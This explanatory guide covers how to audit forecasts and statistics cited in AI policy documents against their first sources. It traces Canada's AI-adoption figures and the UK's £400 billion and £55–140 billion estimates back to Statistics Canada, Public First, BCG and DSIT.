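# Auditing forecasts and capability estimates cited in AI policy documents against their sources

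## What does an audit of a cited number check?

An audit of a cited number is a documented check of that number against its first source, the publication where it originated, and it ends in a stated verdict. A national AI strategy may cite the sum that AI will add to the economy, the electricity that data centres will draw by 2030, the length of task that an AI system can finish, or the odds that AI causes a catastrophe. Governments usually take these figures from a statistical agency, a consultancy, a research paper, an AI company or another government. Auditors mostly check headline numbers, the ones that a policy document or its press release puts forward. These need checking because people who repeat a number often drop its conditions, such as its date, the exact wording of a survey question, or the word "could".

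### Canada's 12%

On 4 June 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, launched a national AI strategy at Toronto General Hospital. "Only 12% of Canadian businesses are using AI today," he said, according to the official transcript, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*. The accompanying press release, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, set a target of 60% by 2034. Low adoption was a large part of the case for the strategy and its spending.

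The 12% comes from Statistics Canada's quarterly survey of employers. In spring 2025, 12.2% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous 12 months. The agency asked again a year later and published the result on 27 May 2026, eight days before the launch. *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, second quarter 2026* (2026) gives the share as 19.2%, up from 6.1% in 2024.

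The law professor Michael Geist examined the government's adoption claims the following month in *Outdated Data and Dubious Comparisons*. He objected to the age of the figure, to comparisons between surveys with different questions, and to the countries the government compared with Canada.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the federal industry department (ISED), is inconsistent about the age of the 12% figure. It correctly dates the figure to the year between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but further down the government promises to raise adoption from "12 percent today". An auditor would pass the first statement and fail the second. Businesses had given the answers behind the figure thirteen months before Carney spoke. Geist grants that the government may have had nothing newer while it was drafting the strategy, which could explain the wording there, but a speech is easier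 to change in eight days.

The outdated figure affects the policy's diagnosis of slow adoption more than its target. Reaching 60% in 2034 takes 5.3 percentage points a year from 12.2% in 2025, or 5.1 from 19.2% in 2026. But business adoption had just risen by 6.1 points in one year and 7.0 in the next. If it kept rising at the latest pace, it would pass 60% in 2032, two years early. This weakens the case for a policy based on slow adoption, though the pace may not hold.

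An audit also checks the question that businesses answered. The agency asked about AI used "to produce goods or deliver services", but Carney left out those words. A firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot might well answer no to that question and yes to a looser one. Geist lists Canadian results from looser questions, and these can all be correct alongside the agency's figure. The Canadian Federation of Independent Business found that 45% of businesses use generative AI at least occasionally, and the consultancy KPMG found that 93% of the business leaders it surveyed reported some use in their organisations.

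A change to a US survey suggests how much a question's wording can affect an adoption rate. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) put American adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of that year. Under the old wording the 2025 figure was 9.25%, according to the adoption table in the G7's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, a guide to AI for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Some of the difference is presumably real growth, since the rate had risen by 3.9 points over the year before the change. The rest probably comes from the wording. Canada's 12% is not directly comparable with America's 18%, because the Canadian question was narrower.

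The international comparison is the weakest of the strategy's cited figures. Officials wrote that only about 8% of Canadian SMEs had adopted AI, against 29 to 42% in the Nordic countries, 26% in Germany and 18% in France. The German number covers all enterprises with at least ten employees, including large ones. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) traces it to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and gives 25.97% for that group and 23.06% for enterprises with 10 to 49 employees. Canada's survey includes businesses with as few as one employee. A note in the G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) warns that methods vary by country and that comparability is limited.

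The 8% is also hard to reconcile with the G7 blueprint, which gives about 12.5% for smaller Canadian companies and 17.9% for those with 100 or more employees. If the rate for smaller companies were 8%, more than two in five Canadian businesses would need to have at least 100 employees for the national rate to be 12.2%, and the real share is far lower. The 8% must therefore come from a different survey or use a different definition, but the sentence in the strategy doesn't identify either.

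Geist's own comparison needs checking too. He argues that Canada looks worse because its survey includes the smallest employers, who are less likely to adopt AI. But Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), published a week after the launch, puts adoption at 19.9% among businesses with one to four employees, slightly above the national 19.2%. Larger businesses must therefore average slightly below 19.2% (those with 100 or more employees reach 27.8%, but there are few of them), so leaving out the smallest firms would not obviously raise Canada's figure. Geist also compares Canada's 2026 figure with 2025 figures of 20.2% across the OECD and 19.95% in the EU, and concludes that Canada is roughly in line. But Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reported from Eurostat's data that the EU's rate had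 jumped from 13.48% to 19.95% in a single year, and another such year would put Europe well ahead again. Canada may really lag, and an audit can show that the government's comparison was badly built without settling whether it does.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and potentials

Unlike an adoption rate, most numbers in AI policy describe the future. People label these numbers loosely, so an auditor has to work out what kind of statement the original source contains.

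A model here is a set of rules, usually equations, that turns inputs into an output. An assumption is an input that the modeller chose instead of measuring. For example, a deliberately simple model of Canadian adoption might start at 19.2% in 2026 and add the same number of percentage points every year. The starting value is measured, but the yearly rise is an assumption. With a rise of 5 points, the model gives 59.2% in 2034. That result is a **projection**, which is what the model gives if the assumption holds, with no claim that it will.

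Running the model again with 3 points a year and with 7 gives 43.2% and 75.2% for 2034. Each set of assumptions is a **scenario**, one of several that the modeller explores. Elsewhere, a scenario may be a storyline with few or no equations. If the modeller presents 59.2% as the middle or preferred case, that is the **central estimate**. Neither a scenario nor a central estimate is by itself a **forecast**, which states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability, such as a 70% chance that adoption passes 50% by 2034.

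A **potential** is what would happen if everybody who could use the technology did so, or if some obstacle disappeared, whether or not anyone expects that. In the 2026 survey, 40.0% of Canadian businesses said AI was not relevant to what they produce. If every other business adopted it, the rate would be 60%, which is a potential. The government's target is also 60%, probably by coincidence, but a target is what a government intends to achieve.

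A minister who reads this exercise might announce that adoption "will reach 75% by 2034". The modeller did calculate 75.2%, but the minister has taken the fastest scenario, dropped the assumption and presented a projection as a forecast. Checking that a number appears in its source is therefore only the first step of an audit.

Canada's launch documents contain nearly all of these kinds of number. In its strategy, ISED writes that AI is "forecasted" to raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1% a year, and that "some estimates" have generative AI adding $187 billion annually by 2030, which reads more like a potential. The Prime Minister of Canada's press release describes a global AI market "projected" to reach US$4.8 trillion by 2033 but names no source, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone projected that sum in the strict sense, or under what assumptions. Because the verb in a policy document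 is weak evidence about the kind of number behind it, an auditor goes by what the original author did.

What to look for depends on the subject. Claims of economic gain, such as the £400 billion that the UK government has cited for AI, usually depend on how many firms adopt the technology and how soon. Electricity figures tend to come from scenarios, so the choice of scenario can matter more than anything else in the citation. A capability estimate is a measured or inferred statement of what an AI system can do under specified test conditions. If a citation omits one of those conditions, it is likely to be the kind of task, the success rate or the tools that the testers gave the system. Estimates of catastrophic risk are mostly people's judgements, so the auditor checks who answered and the exact question they were answering.

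### Support, quality and outcome

Three different checks go by the name of fact-checking, and they need different skills.

An audit of support checks whether the first source contains what the policy document attributes to it. In a second example from Carney's speech, he credited AI with contributing $140 billion to the Canadian economy over the past decade, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's transcript. ISED's strategy, published for the same launch, attributes the sum to the whole digital sector, which employs about 800,000 people and "contributes over $140 billion to GDP"; 150,000 of those jobs have a direct connection with AI. Unless there is another $140 billion figure somewhere, the speechwriters credited AI with the whole sector's contribution, though it accounts for fewer than one in five of the sector's jobs, and apparently also presented an annual amount as a ten-year total.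 An auditor can find this discrepancy by comparing the two documents, without any knowledge of economics.

An audit also checks the conclusions that a document draws from its numbers. Officials wrote in the strategy that low literacy and low trust are the "binding constraints" on deeper adoption, citing surveys of the public. According to Statistics Canada, businesses gave other reasons. Besides the 40.0% that called AI irrelevant, 13.4% named cybersecurity or privacy and 10.6% named cost. Geist concludes that most non-adopters lack a convincing use for AI. He may be right, but an owner who knows little about AI could call it irrelevant for that reason, which would make low literacy the cause. The evidence in the strategy does not support so strong a claim about firms, though it does not refute it either.

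In a quality review, the reviewer judges whether the source's model or survey is sound. For the adoption figures, they would start with the sample. Statistics Canada drew a stratified random sample of 21,105 businesses for the 2026 round, got answers from 9,251 (about 44%), and weighted them to represent all employers. The reviewer would ask whether the businesses that replied resemble those that did not, and whether the person who fills in the form knows what software the staff use. With an economic model, the reviewer would ask whether the assumptions are plausible. Competent reviewers often disagree on these questions, whereas two people checking whether a source supports the same cited claim should usually reach the same verdict.

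Scoring checks, after the event, whether a forecast came true. In the third quarter of 2025, 14.5% of Canadian businesses planned to use AI over the next 12 months, according to Statistics Canada's *Business Conditions in Canada, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Adoption in spring 2026 was 19.2%, but how well the plans predicted it depends on how the 14.5% is read. The strategy treats it as the new total, with adoption "rising to" that level. *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026), from the agency's own research series, describes "an additional 14.5%" as planning to adopt, which would bring the total to 26.7% when added to the existing 12.2%. Adoption therefore either exceeded the plans by 4.7 percentage points or fell short by 7.5, though the periods do not match exactly, which blurs both results a little. An auditor has to settle which reading is right,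 which is a question of support, before scoring the number. American firms' plans were more accurate in a similar test. The Federal Reserve found that about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June was in line with that.

A number can pass one of these checks and fail another. If an official in 2025 had carelessly reported the 14.5% as "nearly a fifth", the claim would have failed an audit of support, but the figure would have proved almost exactly right a year later. An accurate quotation of a very poor model's estimate passes on support but fails on quality. A well-made forecast that gives an event a 20% chance does not become a worse forecast if the event happens, since events with that probability sometimes do happen. Scoring probabilities properly therefore takes many forecasts.

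Scoring a forecast also requires that someone still measures the same thing on the forecast's target date. Canada's adoption survey ended in August 2026. Friesen (2026) reported in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* that, in the survey's last release, planned use had more than doubled since 2024, while 52.7% of businesses still had no plans to use AI. A successor programme, TechStat, will publish its first business figures in 2027. If its designers choose a broader question, as the Census Bureau did, the measured adoption rate could rise several percentage points towards the 60% target even if no more firms adopt AI.

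### What governments cite

*Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) reports the largest count of what government documents cite. It covers more than 1.2 million government documents from 2000 to 2024, each with at least one reference, collected from the Overton database. Of these documents, 52% cite only policy sources, meaning publications by governments, international organisations and think tanks. Another 24% cite only scholarly work, and 24% cite both. Government agencies wrote 80% of the policy sources.

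An auditor who follows a reference will therefore often reach another official report, which may itself have taken the number from elsewhere. But this varies by subject. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger estimate that a document on technology has a 53% chance of citing scholarly work, and one on macroeconomics 61%, so AI strategies may cite research more often than the average government paper does. The study is not specific to AI, and American documents make up about 45% of the collection. It also counts references without checking whether the sources support the claims. A count of references also misses figures that have none, like the US$4.8 trillion in the Canadian press release. An auditor must find out where such a figure came from before checking it.

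## How is a headline number traced to its first source?

An auditor traces a number backwards along its citation chain, the series of documents that links the policy document to the number's first source. Some of these documents cite the previous one in a footnote, while others only name a source in the text or give none. The UK government's claim that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 is a good example because the chain is short, every document in it is public, and the wording changed at almost every step.

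### Six steps

1. Copy the claim word for word, with its section number and date, and save the page. Governments sometimes edit web pages after publication.
2. Split the claim into its quantity, unit, place, date, condition and attribution (whoever gets the credit for the number). For money, the unit includes whether the sum is for one year or a total over several. Write "none given" for any missing part.
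3. Follow the footnote to the next document, find the number there, and repeat until the trail reaches authors who produced the number instead of repeating it. They will usually write something like "we estimate" and describe a method. If there is no footnote, search for the number together with a distinctive phrase from the claim, and read the oldest results first.
4. Find the edition that the policy document cites. Consultancies and agencies reissue reports under nearly identical titles with different numbers inside.
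5. Find the scenario, table or methods paragraph behind the number. Authors shorten their own findings when they write a summary, so the summary alone is not enough.
6. Record who paid for the source, when it came out and which version the auditor read.

It helps to split the claim into its parts before opening the source, because someone who has just seen in the source that a figure is annual will tend to read "annual" into a claim that doesn't contain the word.

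### From Google's report to a "skills gap"

The number comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report that Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. Most of the report concerns existing products such as Search and Maps, which Public First estimates contributed £118 billion that year. The £400 billion is a forecast from the executive summary, where Public First writes that generative AI tools, meaning software that produces text, images or code, "could create over £400 billion in value for the UK economy by 2030", equivalent to annual growth of 2.6%. Later in the report, Public First attributes the gain to "AI", and in a foreword Debbie Weinstein, who then ran Google in the UK, attributes it to "AI-powered innovation". The methods paragraph is headed "Potential Economic Impact of Generative AI", so generative AI is the safest cause for an auditor to record.

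The best-known condition on the number, that the gain would come "under the right conditions", is from *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), Google's blog post announcing the report. The web edition of the report does not contain those words. Its closest equivalent is a list of policies on skills, research, regulation and computing that Google thought the UK needed in order to benefit fully.

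Reporters began simplifying the claim immediately. Computer Weekly's *Google research highlights UK economic benefits of widespread AI adoption* opened with a £400bn boost, leaving out "over" and the condition. It also quoted Paul Scully, then the technology minister, welcoming Google's findings, so a minister had publicly backed the research about 18 months before the figure entered a government plan. Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023) reported that the estimate left out the impact on some jobs and businesses. If so, the £400 billion is a gross gain, before subtracting losses. The methods paragraph doesn't mention this exclusion.

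The number appeared in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan at a minister's request, and the UK government published it as an independent report. According to section 2.4, AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030". This wording omits "over", refers to AI adoption in general instead of generative AI tools, and replaces "value" with growth in the economy. The last change matters because "value" can include things that aren't counted in economic output. For example, Public First's report also estimates how much people would need to be paid to give up Google Search, which is free to use.

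Footnote 19 of the plan credits Public First and gives the report's title, but it omits the page number and gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Clifford's team opened the report on 15 October 2024, which may explain the mistake. The wrong year could send an auditor looking for a different edition. Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026) leads with £140 billion, but that is the economic activity Google's products supported in 2025, not the potential of AI by 2030. A reader could guess at a connection to Google from the cited report's title, but the footnote doesn't mention that Google paid for the work.

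The phrase "under the right conditions" was lost before the £400bn figure reached the public, but the documents don't show that Clifford or anyone else deleted it. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) attributes the phrase to the report, which would make its absence from Clifford's plan look like a cut. But the phrase comes from the blog post, and the plan cites the report instead, so Clifford's team may never have seen it. They also kept "could" and followed the number with steps for the government to take "to capture the benefits".

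Public First itself made the next change. Stanton (2025), in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, a summary of a further report for Google, gives the potential as "up to £400 billion in annual economic growth", half of which depends on getting the workforce to use AI. The change from "over" to "up to" turns £400 billion from a minimum into a maximum. Read literally, the new wording also means that the economy would grow by more than a tenth every year. Stanton presumably means that annual output would end up £400 billion higher.

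In October 2025 Skills England, the government's skills agency, published research on AI training by Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London. The agency's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) also gives the figure as "up to £400 billion", and credits both the Action Plan and the Public First report by name. The figure is therefore easier to trace from the summary than from the plan, where the source is in a footnote. It is unclear whether the agency took "up to" from Public First or arrived at it independently.

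The Skills England press release, *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, is the least reliable source in the chain. Its title presents a possible gain from AI adoption as the size of a skills shortage. Ameen's evidence was six workshops, a roundtable and desk research, and her published summary does not give missing skills a monetary value. Even on Stanton's split, only £200 billion depends on the workforce. The text credits the number to the Action Plan alone, so a reader who stops there has a government agency citing a government plan. Further down, a Google policy director welcomes the new training tools and mentions a productivity boost "worth billions", but the release does not connect Google with the £400 billion.

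Parliament eventually got a clearer answer after Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow AI minister, asked on 9 October 2026 for the evidence behind the Action Plan's figure and whether the government would publish the underlying analysis. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 26 October, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of written question 32092. Narayan restored the words "generative AI tools", "over" and "value", and stated that Google had commissioned the report. Alongside the old figure, he gave the government's own later estimate of £55 to £140 billion in 2030. A minister had already given the House of Lords that range 19 days after the skills press release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Narayan also wrote that the underlying analysis was "already publicly available", but only the report and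 a description of its method are public, not the calculation.

### What Public First calculated

The consultants describe their method in six bullet points in an appendix. They started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks about 800 occupations into about 17,000 work tasks. They used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to estimate the likelihood that AI could cut the time for each task by at least half. Then they weighted the tasks in each occupation by importance, frequency and relevance, and calculated the share of the occupation AI could take on. They combined the occupations into broader categories using American employment and wages, and matched American occupations to British ones. Finally, they assumed, based on the history of earlier technologies, that the full economic effect would take 10 to 20 years.

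A job might have three tasks, weighted 50%, 30% and 20%. If the language model classifies the first and last as tasks whose time AI could halve, the job scores 70%. If AI then exactly halved the time those two tasks take, and the weights matched the hours spent, the worker would save 35% of their time. Public First describes the score as the proportion of tasks that could be "automated", though it tested only whether AI could halve the time they take.

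Getting from such scores to £400 billion takes several more steps that the appendix doesn't cover. It has no formula for turning a share of tasks into pounds. It does not identify the language model, its instructions or how likely a time saving had to be before a task counted, and it reports no check of the model's answers against human judgement. It also leaves out the share of firms assumed to be using AI by 2030, the base year and whether the figure is in 2023 prices. The estimate is a single figure with no range.

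Public First also did not state in 2023 whether £400 billion was an annual sum or a running total. The 2.6% growth rate fits an annual sum much better, provided that 2.6% is what AI adds and not the growth of the whole economy. UK output was roughly £2.5 trillion in 2022. Six years of compound growth at 2.6% would raise annual output by 16.7%, or about £417 billion, and seven years would raise it by about £492 billion. If £400 billion were instead the total extra output over seven years, AI would need to add only about 0.6% a year. The annual reading also agrees with Stanton's later use of "annual".

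Other numbers in the report are harder to reconcile with its estimate that £400 billion from AI would bring in £200 billion. In one passage, the consultants estimate that an economy 16% larger would provide over £150 billion more for public services, but 16% of £2.5 trillion is also £400 billion. The word "over" may cover part of the difference, and the consultants may have used a different tax share for 2030.

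Time savings don't account for the total either. Public First values the 17 million working hours a week saved by Google Search and office tools at £35 billion, or about £40 an hour if the £35 billion is a yearly sum. It also estimates that generative AI could save the average worker over 100 hours a year. At £40 an hour, 100 hours for each of around 33 million workers would be worth about £130 billion. To reach £400 billion, each would have to save roughly 300 hours a year. The consultants may have expected much better tools by 2030, or counted gains besides saved time, but a reader can't tell which.

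### Does a 10 to 20 year effect fit "by 2030"?

If the period began in 2023, the full effect would arrive between 2033 and 2043. Part of the gain could still come by 2030, so this doesn't contradict the claim. The size of that part depends on how fast firms adopt the technology, which the appendix leaves out.

If the effect built up evenly, 2030 would be 70% of the way through a 10-year transition and 35% of the way through a 20-year one. If £400 billion is the partial effect at that point, the full effect would be between about £570 billion and £1.1 trillion a year. If AI also exactly halves the time for every task that passes the test, and output rises in proportion to the time saved, then between 46% and 91% of all work would have to pass. The lower end seems possible, but the upper end seems hard to believe. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, which would push both percentages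 up.

Another possibility is that £400 billion is the full potential effect and "by 2030" was wrongly attached to it. In that case AI would need to halve the time for only about 32% of work, a more ordinary result for this kind of study. The published method can neither confirm this nor rule it out. An auditor could settle the question by asking Public First for the adoption curve and the year-by-year results.

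### Does it matter that Google paid?

Companies pay for a good deal of competent economic research, so a commissioned estimate isn't necessarily wrong. Governments often have no estimate of their own when a new technology appears. Public First states in the report that it derived all the information itself, from public sources and its own non-Google data. It adds that Google "has not supplied any additional data, nor does it endorse any estimates made". The report attributes the policy recommendations to Google.

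The part about endorsement is hard to reconcile with Google's use of the number. Weinstein's foreword calls the £400 billion "an untapped potential that can benefit everyone across the UK". Google repeated the figure in a 2024 policy paper, citing the 2023 report in a footnote. Weinstein was more careful this time, and ITPro's *Google says UK needs policy step change to embrace its AI potential* quotes her as adding that "these benefits will not come automatically". Public First may well have worked without interference, but Google had an interest in the result and promoted it.

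The funder does not seem to determine the size of an estimate either. LBC's *AI could deliver £50bn boost to UK economy by 2030, report suggests* (2026) reports an estimate from the consultancy EY that continued AI investment could leave the economy nearly £50 billion larger by 2030. The British Chambers of Commerce published modelling in November 2026 in which AI raises GDP by about 2% or by more than 10% by the end of 2031, depending on adoption. ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026) notes that Anthropic, an AI developer, researched both adoption scenarios, so commercial interest was compatible with a low figure as well as a high one. The £400 billion is about 16% of the UK's 2022 output, which is above both of the Chambers' results but not hugely above the higher one.

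The Chambers' numbers are easier to check than Public First's, even from a short news article. In the moderate scenario, AI raises productivity by 35% across 4% of work tasks, so the overall gain is 1.4%. In the high scenario, it raises productivity by 57% across 12% of tasks, for an overall gain of 6.8%. In both cases the GDP gain is about 1.5 times that figure, which suggests that the modellers applied a standard multiplier for the extra investment that follows a rise in productivity. A reader who thinks 12% of tasks is too many can substitute a lower figure. Public First's estimate gives the reader no inputs to change, and that is a better reason for caution than Google's funding.

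### Other figures of £400 billion

A search for the number can easily lead to the wrong source, even when the title, consultancy and number all match. According to ITPro, Google's 2024 policy paper was called *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*. Public First used the same title for a report for Microsoft. That report also contains the words "over £400 billion", but there the figure refers to a different quantity, what digital technology has already created for the UK in the era of the personal computer.

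A more recent figure of around £400 billion is the Boston Consulting Group's estimate of what broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools could add to UK GDP over a decade (BCG, 2026). According to BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note*, the figure adds up the extra output in every year from 2027 to 2036. It is the bottom of a range across three scenarios that runs up to £1 trillion. An official who cited it as confirming the Action Plan would be comparing a ten-year total with what is almost certainly an annual figure.

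The finished record for the Action Plan's claim, with BCG's figure entered under the same headings, shows where the three differ:

| | UK government's plan, January 2025 | Public First, July 2023 | BCG, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | £400bn | Over £400bn | Around £400bn, lowest of three scenarios |
| Unit | Growth in the economy; annual or total not given | "Value"; probably annual output | GDP, ten-year total |
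| Place | UK | UK, based on US job data | UK |
| Date | By 2030 | By 2030; full effect in 10 to 20 years | 2027 to 2036 |
| Condition | "Could", with AI adoption | "Could", with generative AI tools | Firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted the internet |
| Attribution | Public First, dated 2024 | Own estimate | Own estimate |
| Location | Section 2.4, footnote 19 | Executive summary; methods appendix | Executive summary; methodology note |
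| Funder | Not given for the £400bn | Google | No outside funder named in the note |
| Version | GOV.UK page | Web edition | PDF |

Like Public First's consultants, BCG's began with the work that AI can affect, but BCG's published the rest of the calculation. For each sector, they multiplied the productivity gain of a worker who uses AI, the share of the sector's work that AI can affect, and the rise in the share of firms using AI. They expect the share of firms using AI to rise from 8% in 2026 to about 76% in 2036, along an S-shaped curve fitted to the spread of the internet in the UK. The 8% covers only firms that process data with machine learning, while about 35% of firms use AI of any kind, according to the same official survey.

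A reader can use the curve's parameters to estimate the 2030 gain implied by BCG's £400 billion total. Adoption would be about 29% that year, delivering 31% of the 2036 gain. The yearly shares for the decade add up to 5.1, so the £400 billion equals 5.1 years of gains at the 2036 level, or about £78 billion a year. That is close to 3% of UK output, which is consistent with the productivity increase BCG expects from AI, about 0.3 percentage points a year. The gain in 2030 would be 31% of the £78 billion, or about £24 billion.

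On the annual reading, Public First's figure for 2030 is therefore about 16 times BCG's. Even BCG's most optimistic scenario gives about £61 billion for that year. This doesn't show that Public First was wrong, because BCG's curve starts three years later and BCG assumed that AI would get no better than it is now, which it regards as conservative. BCG also warns that its result "is not a GDP forecast", a caveat that the next document to cite it could easily leave out.

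## How does one decide whether the source supports the claim?

Once the auditor has split the claim into parts and found the right table in the source, they only have to compare each part with the table. Seven tests catch most errors. Their order matters a little, because failing any of the first three is often enough to decide the verdict.

1. Quantity. Do the claim and the source measure the same thing? Productivity, output, savings and "value" are all different.
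2. Unit. Are both sums annual, or both totals over the same years?
3. Date. Does the number belong to the year that the claim attaches to it?
4. Scenario. Which of the source's cases produced it?
5. Range. If the source gives a range, does the document quote all of it or only the top?
6. Condition. Has the source's "if" survived?
7. Credit. Did the named organisation produce the number, or did somebody else calculate it from that organisation's work?

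The auditor then chooses one of five verdicts:

- Supported: the source contains the claim, and any change of wording is harmless.
- Supported but missing a qualification: the number is right, but the document leaves out something that a reader needs in order to understand it.
- Not supported: the source doesn't address what the document claims. The "£400bn AI skills gap" belongs here.
- Contradicted: the source addresses the same point and gives a different answer.
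- Untraceable: the auditor can find no public first source. One example is the US$4.8 trillion in Canada's press release.

Each verdict covers one claim, so a sentence with two claims may need two verdicts. Each verdict also needs a date, because governments sometimes publish the working behind their estimates late.

### The £55 to £140 billion model

The UK government's own estimate of what AI could add in 2030 is £55 to £140 billion in gross value added (GVA), a measure of output close to GDP. *AI Skills Boost* (2026), a government explainer for a training programme, shows how the range was calculated. The explainer is dated 28 January 2026, and anyone who audited the range before then would probably have had to call it untraceable.

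Analysts at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) started from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a 2025 OECD working paper. It puts AI's contribution to UK labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over ten years, across three scenarios. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) describe their scenarios in a policy brief with the same title. In the slow scenario, AI spreads through firms as fast as electricity did and can do only what language models could in 2023. In the medium scenario it spreads as fast as computers and the internet did, and in the rapid scenario as fast as mobile phones did. The medium and rapid scenarios both assume developers build extra software on top of the 2023 models, so AI can help with more tasks.

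None of these results is in pounds. DSIT made the conversion in five steps and published a worked example for the medium case:

1. Adoption in 2030: 5.0% × (47.0% ÷ 5.0%)^(6/10) = 19.2%
2. Adoption adjustment: 19.2% ÷ 47.0% = 40.8%
3. Total productivity uplift by 2034: (1 + 0.97%)^10 − 1 = 10.1%
4. Adjusted uplift in 2030: 10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%
5. Added GVA in 2030: 4.1% × £2,840 billion = £117 billion

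The first step assumes that the share of firms using AI grows by the same factor every year, from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034. By 2030 the share reaches 19.2%, which is 40.8% of its final level. The third step compounds the paper's medium growth rate over the decade, and the fourth takes 40.8% of the result as the 2030 figure. The last step converts that figure to pounds using £2,840 billion, which is GVA in 2024 plus the 10.6% growth that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, expected by 2030.

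DSIT also published the inputs for the other two cases, so a reader can fill in the missing steps with a spreadsheet:

| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Extra productivity growth a year | 0.39 points | 0.97 points | 1.27 points |
| Adoption in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Adoption adjustment | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Total uplift by 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
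| Adjusted uplift in 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Added GVA in 2030 | £55bn | £117bn | £141bn |

The sums therefore reproduce the published range, with £141 billion rounded down. (Repeating them requires keeping the decimals until the end, since 4.1% of £2,840 billion is £116 billion.) DSIT's explainer supports the claim that AI could add £55 to £140 billion in 2030. If the OECD paper were the only source, the claim would fail the first test, because the paper estimates productivity growth and DSIT estimated GVA. Converting one to the other assumes, among other things, that total hours worked stay the same.

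The two ends of the range are scenarios, and DSIT attaches no probability to either of them or to the values in between. The midpoint between £55 billion and £140 billion is about £98 billion, well below the medium result.

### How much depends on the path to 2030?

DSIT calls its estimate "highly uncertain". Most of the uncertainty presumably comes from the OECD paper, but an audit of whether the paper supports the estimate takes the paper's results as given. Some also comes from the steps that DSIT added, which an auditor can easily test by changing one at a time.

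The most literal reading of the paper's medium case is that productivity grows by an extra 0.97% every year from 2024. Six years of that would raise output by 6.0% in 2030, or about £169 billion. DSIT's estimate of £117 billion is more cautious because its adoption curve delays most of the gain until after 2030.

The curve also has a different shape from the one in the paper. DSIT's curve keeps speeding up, whereas Filippucci and colleagues assume an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. An S-curve that passes through the same 5% and 47% and levels off at 100% of firms would reach 22.3% in 2030, and the medium case would come to £136 billion. If adoption levelled off at a lower share of firms, the 2030 figure would be higher still.

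DSIT also raises the estimate by scaling the gain by the level of adoption, although the paper's growth figures describe what AI will add over the coming decade. Because 5% of firms already used AI in 2024, the formula gives about £28 billion of extra output from AI in that year, before the decade's growth has begun. BCG avoids this in its model by scaling with the rise in adoption since the starting year. The same correction would cut DSIT's medium case to £97 billion and the range to about £44 billion to £120 billion.

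The starting adoption rate is also uncertain. DSIT inferred its adoption rates from a chart in the OECD paper, and if the 2024 value were 6% instead of 5%, the medium case would rise by £9 billion. Filippucci and colleagues found that British survey data on AI did not match other countries' closely enough, so they predicted the UK's rate from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries instead of measuring it.

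DSIT published its method, so none of this changes the verdict. But even accepting the OECD paper without question, a careful reader would treat the £117 billion as a range from roughly £100 billion to £170 billion.

### Three later wordings

Government statements soon dropped parts of the range. The UK government's *Free AI training for all*, a press release from the same day as the explainer, describes AI adoption as "potentially unlocking up to £140 billion in annual economic output". Its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), published on 8 June, gives the OECD's productivity estimate and adds that "this would be equivalent to" £55 to £140 billion by 2030. Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor (the UK's finance minister), launched the same adoption plans with a speech. In the official text, *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, she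 cites the OECD and continues: "That can mean up to £140 billion of additional economic output by 2035."

| Test | Press release | Government response | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Economic output | GVA | Economic output |
| Unit | Annual | Not given | Not given |
| Date | Not given | By 2030 | By 2035 |
| Scenario | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Range | Top only | Both ends | Top only |
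| Condition | More AI adoption | AI adoption | None beyond "can" |
| Credit | None | OECD in the text, DSIT's method in a footnote | OECD, in the sentence before |
| Verdict | Supported but missing a qualification | Supported but missing a qualification | Contradicted |

The press release is the only one of the three that makes clear the money is annual. It mainly omits the rest of the range, and the fact that £140 billion requires both the fastest adoption and the extra software. The figure is also badly placed, in a paragraph about free training courses. DSIT's explainer estimates the gain from the training separately, at a little over £7.5 billion a year if 10 million workers each produce 1% more as a result. That is about an eighteenth of the £140 billion. Further down the release, executives from Google and LinkedIn put the gain from AI at over £400 billion, so a journalist could take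 two very different numbers from the same page.

The government response keeps both ends of the range and the right year, but a reader who skips the footnotes will probably think the OECD produced the GVA figure. "The OECD estimated" is accurate enough for the productivity figure but still a little loose, because Filippucci and colleagues note that their work does not necessarily represent the organisation's official views.

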